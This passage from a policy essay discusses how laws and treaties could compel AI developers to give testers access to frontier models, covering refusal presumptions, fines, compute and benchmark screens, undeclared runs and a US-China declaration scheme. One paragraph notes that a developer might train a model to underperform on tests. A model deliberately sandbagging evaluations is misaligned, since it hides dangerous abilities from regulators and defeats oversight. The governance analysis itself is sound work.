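Even a good agreement is useless if the developer refuses to carry it out. Baker and colleagues describe two ways a law or treaty could deal with such a refusal. The rules could presume that a party that won't cooperate has committed the suspected violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or they could make the lack of cooperation a violation in itself.

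Both replace a question about what a model can do with one that outsiders can answer. People outside the company may not know whether an internal model can design a virus, but everyone involved can see when the deadline for access has passed and testers still don't have it.

A fine alone may not stop a developer from refusing access to a valuable model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a federal draft, the Great American AI Act, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. If that were the only penalty for refusing access, refusing for 90 days would cost a developer at most $90 million. The developer might accept that cost if failing the test would keep a product worth more than that off the market. If the law instead treated a refusal as crossing the capability trigger, the developer would face the same obligations as if the model had failed the test, and would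 gain little by refusing.

The EU has something close to both. A model above the compute threshold is already presumed to have high-impact capabilities, so a provider that refuses access can't easily rebut that presumption. The European Commission can also fine the provider for refusing, and Article 92 of the AI Act requires each access request to mention those fines. To keep the model off the market while the dispute continues, the Commission needs preliminary evidence of a breach and grounds for urgency, such as a risk of serious damage to health or safety. A refusal could provide evidence of the breach, but the urgency may be hard to show for a model that no one has tested.

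#### When the rule would be unfair

A refusal is stronger evidence that a model is dangerous when developers of harmless models rarely refuse. In the earlier example, the screen selected 15 dangerous models and 25 harmless ones. If the developers of nine dangerous models and two harmless ones refuse access, 82% of the withheld models are dangerous, and the presumption is usually right. But if the testers' security is poor and fear of theft raises the number of harmless models withheld from two to ten, the figure falls to 47%.

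Iraq obstructed inspectors even after it had suspended its weapons programs, when it still had secrets to protect that were unrelated to the suspected violation. An AI developer might have such secrets too, so its refusal to allow testing would not prove a violation. A company could refuse because the chosen tester works closely with a competitor, because the test requires copying the weights to an insecure building, or because a government customer has classified part of the model.

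Fair rules would let the developer offer another form of access that answered the same question, and an independent party would quickly decide whether it was good enough. Article 92 contains some protection of this kind. The request for access must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. The presumption should also be reversible, so a developer who later admits the testers and passes can drop the extra obligations.

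#### When the rule would be ignored

The rule works only if someone is willing to act on it. Anthropic declined to submit a model to the UK AI Security Institute under a voluntary arrangement, and the institute had no power to restrict the model. Even a regulator with that power might hesitate if businesses or its own government's agencies depended on the developer. Under a treaty, the other party might decide that making an accusation would do more harm than good.

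Under a strong rule against refusing tests, a developer who can't gain by keeping testers out may instead let them in and train the model to underperform. That is still an improvement, because testers with access to the model can sometimes recover a hidden ability, but it makes the quality of the test more important.

### Compelled access at home, agreed warning abroad

Within one country, the government can enforce every step with penalties. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise civil penalties and emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Hashim and colleagues report that the emergency powers would take effect almost immediately. Until the rest of the bill took effect, the government could halt a dangerous model but would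 lack most of the testing system meant to identify such models.

Governments can also reward cooperation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that only developers who accept oversight should be able to get the latest AI chips. A developer would then have a commercial reason to register and declare its runs. The incentive is weaker for developers who already own enough chips or can buy them from another country.

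Rival states may accept only the first half of the sequence. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China could carry out training runs above a set amount of compute only if they declared them in advance and allowed monitoring. Daley calls this weaker than a limit on capability but still useful, since each side could keep developing AI with less risk of being surprised.

| Step | Within one country | Daley's agreement between rivals |
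|---|---|---|
| Find the chips | Owners register clusters by law | A joint technical body compares chip inventories with records of use |
| Declare the run | The developer notifies the regulator | Each state gives advance notice |
| Give access | Testers can examine the model | The joint body can request managed access if evidence suggests a breach |
| Test the model | Government or licensed testers | Not part of the agreement |
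| Act on the result | The regulator can restrict the model | The parties apply consequences agreed in advance for a significant breach |

Managed access usually means a visit on terms that let the host protect unrelated secrets. In this agreement, inspectors would use it to check an undeclared or misreported run, so they wouldn't need to learn how well the model performs. National law would require laboratories and cloud companies to keep tamper-evident records, and the joint body would receive only a narrow part of them.

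If a state gave 30 days' notice of a ten-week run, its rival would have about 100 days before the model was finished. It could use that time to strengthen its computer networks or ask for talks. The rival wouldn't know what the model could do, but each government could test its own country's models. The two might eventually agree to confirm that a test had taken place without revealing the score. That would be easier to accept than opening a model to a rival, but each government would have to trust the other's testers.

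### Dangerous models below the screen

The paired design can't test a model that the screen doesn't select. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four ways to build a highly capable model below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using far more compute than usual on each answer. A law could partly address the first three by also counting the compute used to train any earlier model that the developer built on. This wouldn't help with the fourth, because the extra compute is used after training.

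*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests adjusting the threshold when a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute than before. If models trained with 10²⁵ operations could do what had previously taken 10²⁶, a regulator could lower the threshold tenfold. But Heim and Koessler point out that better methods would also let many more startups and universities train models above a given level of ability, and a lower threshold would cover them all. The regulator would then have to test more models with the same staff.

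Another option they mention is a threshold that moves automatically, such as one set at a tenth of the compute used for the largest model. That would keep the number of selected models fairly small, but the threshold could rise when it should fall. If the largest run used 10²⁷ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁶, and by Anthropic's account most of the Claude models released in 2026 would fall below it.

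A second way to choose models for testing, by benchmark performance, seems better. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes auditing general-purpose models and systems that are no more than a year behind the state of the art across a broad set of benchmarks. An efficient model would qualify however little compute it used. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 93 days behind the best closed models in December, would be included. Benchmarks are much cheaper to run than tests for dangerous abilities, and a company selling a model usually wants high scores. It has no such reason to publish a score for an internal model, so this method would work best for products.

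### Undeclared training runs

A developer can also avoid testing by not declaring a run. Transformer's article called this very unlikely, since a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model while lying to the government, with a good chance of getting caught. That argument is fairly convincing for a large company in a country with effective courts, but less so for a state, or for a run just above a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which cost only about $7 million in computing at 2024 prices.

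Lifland argues that approval before training requires an auditor to verify both how a company uses its known compute and that it has no hidden compute. A compute screen requires the same checks, because a developer could declare its ordinary models and train its best one elsewhere. If a model crosses the capability trigger and the developer has to stop training stronger versions, the verifier may need to repeat these checks to confirm that the training has stopped.

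The penalty for not declaring a training run should reflect the testing the developer avoided. If the penalty is only a fine for late paperwork, a developer who expects its model to fail the test may prefer the fine. The law could instead presume that a model from a deliberately hidden run has crossed the capability trigger until testers find otherwise. An honest miscalculation of compute near the threshold deserves a lighter penalty, especially when the rules permit an error of 30%.

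### Tests that miss an ability

A test that misses an ability may make the model look safer than if nobody had tested it. Fine-tuning, larger token budgets and a trigger set below the dangerous level would reduce such errors. A second team using different methods can also help. In the 200-model example, a second test that found 80% of what the first had missed would catch 2.4 of the three remaining dangerous models above the screen. It would catch fewer if both teams made the same mistakes, which they probably would if they used similar questions.

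None of this helps much with an ability that nobody has thought to test, so some protections must not depend on test results. Rules could require developers to protect the weights of every model above the screen and to report serious incidents, which could lead to new tests. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. This would give developers a financial reason to keep looking for dangerous behavior after a model has passed its tests. But a lawsuit comes only after the harm, and it may be worth little if the damage exceeds what the company can pay.
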